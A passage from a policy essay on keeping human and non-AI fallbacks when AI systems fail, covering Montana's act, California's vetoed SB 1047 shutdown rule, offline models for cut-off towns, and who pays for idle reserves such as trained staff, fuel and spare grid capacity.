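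Most of the Act protects the right to own and use computers. Government restrictions on that right must serve a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the final text lists the risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still defend a future shutdown rule, but probably with more difficulty.

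California's SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models*) would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models promptly. They would also have had to describe in writing when they would do so, and to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would initially have applied to models that took more than $100 million of computing to train, and to some models derived from them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

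The bill's clause about disruption addressed the harm that switching off a model can cause, but left the developer to assess it. Developers seldom know which hospitals have kept their nurses practised at working without the model, and the bill required nothing of the hospitals. Its definition of a full shutdown covered only copies "controlled by a developer", which excludes open-weight copies that other people hold.

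| Rule | Who has to prepare | What they need | Does the rule require a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms | Exit plans and contingency measures | Yes, of the exit plan |
| UK impact tolerances | British financial firms | Ability to keep important services within set limits | Yes, against severe scenarios |
| EU Data Act | Cloud suppliers | Contracts that let customers switch | No |
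| Montana, as introduced | Operators of critical infrastructure | Return to human control and a fallback without AI | Yes |
| Montana, as enacted | Operators of critical infrastructure | A risk management policy | No |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Developers | Ability to shut models down | Not of any fallback |

The two rules in force that require testing apply only to finance. Of the rules in the table, only Montana's original bill would have explicitly required a tested way of working without AI.

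### The case that AI makes a society more resilient

AI may also make societies better at coping with failures. Engineers repairing a network can ask a model to search millions of lines of error logs in minutes. A state that ran short of COBOL programmers, as New Jersey did in 2020, could now ask a model to explain the old programs to younger programmers. But AI also helps attackers. Shelby cites a May 2026 warning by British authorities that the most advanced models were already better at hacking than skilled humans. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

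AI also makes expertise easier to get. A rural clinic that has never had a radiologist can get scans read within minutes. If it later loses the AI system, it is no worse off than before, provided it kept its arrangement to send scans to a city hospital. But if the hospital has dismissed its radiologists in the meantime, the clinic is worse off than it was before AI.

The argument is strongest for offline models. People in a town cut off from the world could ask a model on a laptop how to purify water, set a bone or repair a pump, and get answers fitted to their circumstances, which no textbook can give. Power is manageable, because a laptop that draws 50 watts can run for much of the day on one or two solar panels. Hardware is a bigger problem, because even a town with spare laptops will eventually run out of them, while a printed manual may last a century.

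The town would also need people who can tell when the model is wrong. Suppose repairing a pump takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If a mechanic catches and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of a correct repair rises to about 90%. A better model needs less checking. Some mistakes are obvious at once because the pump doesn't start, but a wrong drug dose may go unnoticed until the patient dies.

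An offline model is therefore most useful to a town that still has a mechanic and a nurse. It could also help the mechanic and nurse train others. But an offline model is no help if a government has withdrawn AI systems because they have become dangerous in general, unless officials exempt older and weaker models.

### Who pays for idle capacity

All these reserves cost money every year and may never be needed. Suppose a private firm processes the benefit claims and has a 2% chance each year of losing its AI system for a long time. The loss would cost the firm $5 million and claimants another $20 million. Keeping staff in practice would prevent both losses and costs $250,000 a year, as before. It saves the firm an average of only $100,000 a year, so the firm has a reason to cut it, even though society has a reason to keep it because it saves the firm and claimants together an average of $500,000.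 A firm that kept the reserve anyway might lose the contract to a cheaper rival.

Some industries keep reserves anyway because the law requires every competitor to keep them. An airliner on a domestic flight in the United States must carry enough fuel to reach its destination, fly on to another airport if the rules require one, and then fly for 45 more minutes. The extra weight burns more fuel on every trip, but no airline can undercut another by leaving the reserve out, and passengers pay for it in their fares. Airline pilots must also pass regular simulator tests, which include handling failures that most of them will never meet in the air.

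Electricity customers pay for spare power stations. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, held an auction that committed $16.1 billion, or about $240 a person, to power suppliers for being available in the year from June 2026. That sum covers stations that run every day as well as those that mostly stand idle, so the spare capacity alone costs much less.

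Reserves can shrink even without competition. In 2010 the US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a network of land-based radio beacons that ships used for navigation, because satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary. The government expected to save $190 million over five years. But in 2018, Congress called for a land-based backup for the timing signals that satellites provide. The Federal Aviation Administration planned to close about a third of another set of beacons and keep roughly 590, enough for an aircraft that loses its satellite signal to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. Likewise, the benefits office needs to keep only enough assessors to handle urgent claims and train others.

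Texas shows what can happen when precautions are voluntary. After a freeze in 2011, federal investigators recommended that power companies protect their equipment against the cold, but the state did not require it. In February 2021, another freeze cut off electricity to more than 4.5 million homes, and the state counted 246 deaths. Some of the power stations reserved for restarting the grid also had trouble in the cold. Texas then made the protection compulsory.

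Reserves in these industries are easier to measure than the skill of reserve staff, because a regulator can count fuel in minutes and spare power in megawatts. To test skill, an inspector could give the office's reserve staff 50 real claims and check their decisions, much as examiners test pilots. Taxpayers would pay for reserves in public offices and hospitals, while private firms would pass the cost on to customers, as airlines do. A government could also charge AI suppliers a fee to fund reserves for essential services, though the suppliers would probably raise their prices to recover it.

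Sharing reserves would cost less. Ten hospitals could pay for one team of practised triage nurses and send it wherever a model fails. Grid operators similarly keep enough reserve to replace the largest single power station rather than all of them. That wasn't enough for Spain and Portugal in April 2025, when nearly the whole system failed at once and Spain drew on power from France and Morocco to restart. The hospitals would face the same problem if they all used one AI supplier, because a failure there could leave all ten needing the nurses at the same time.
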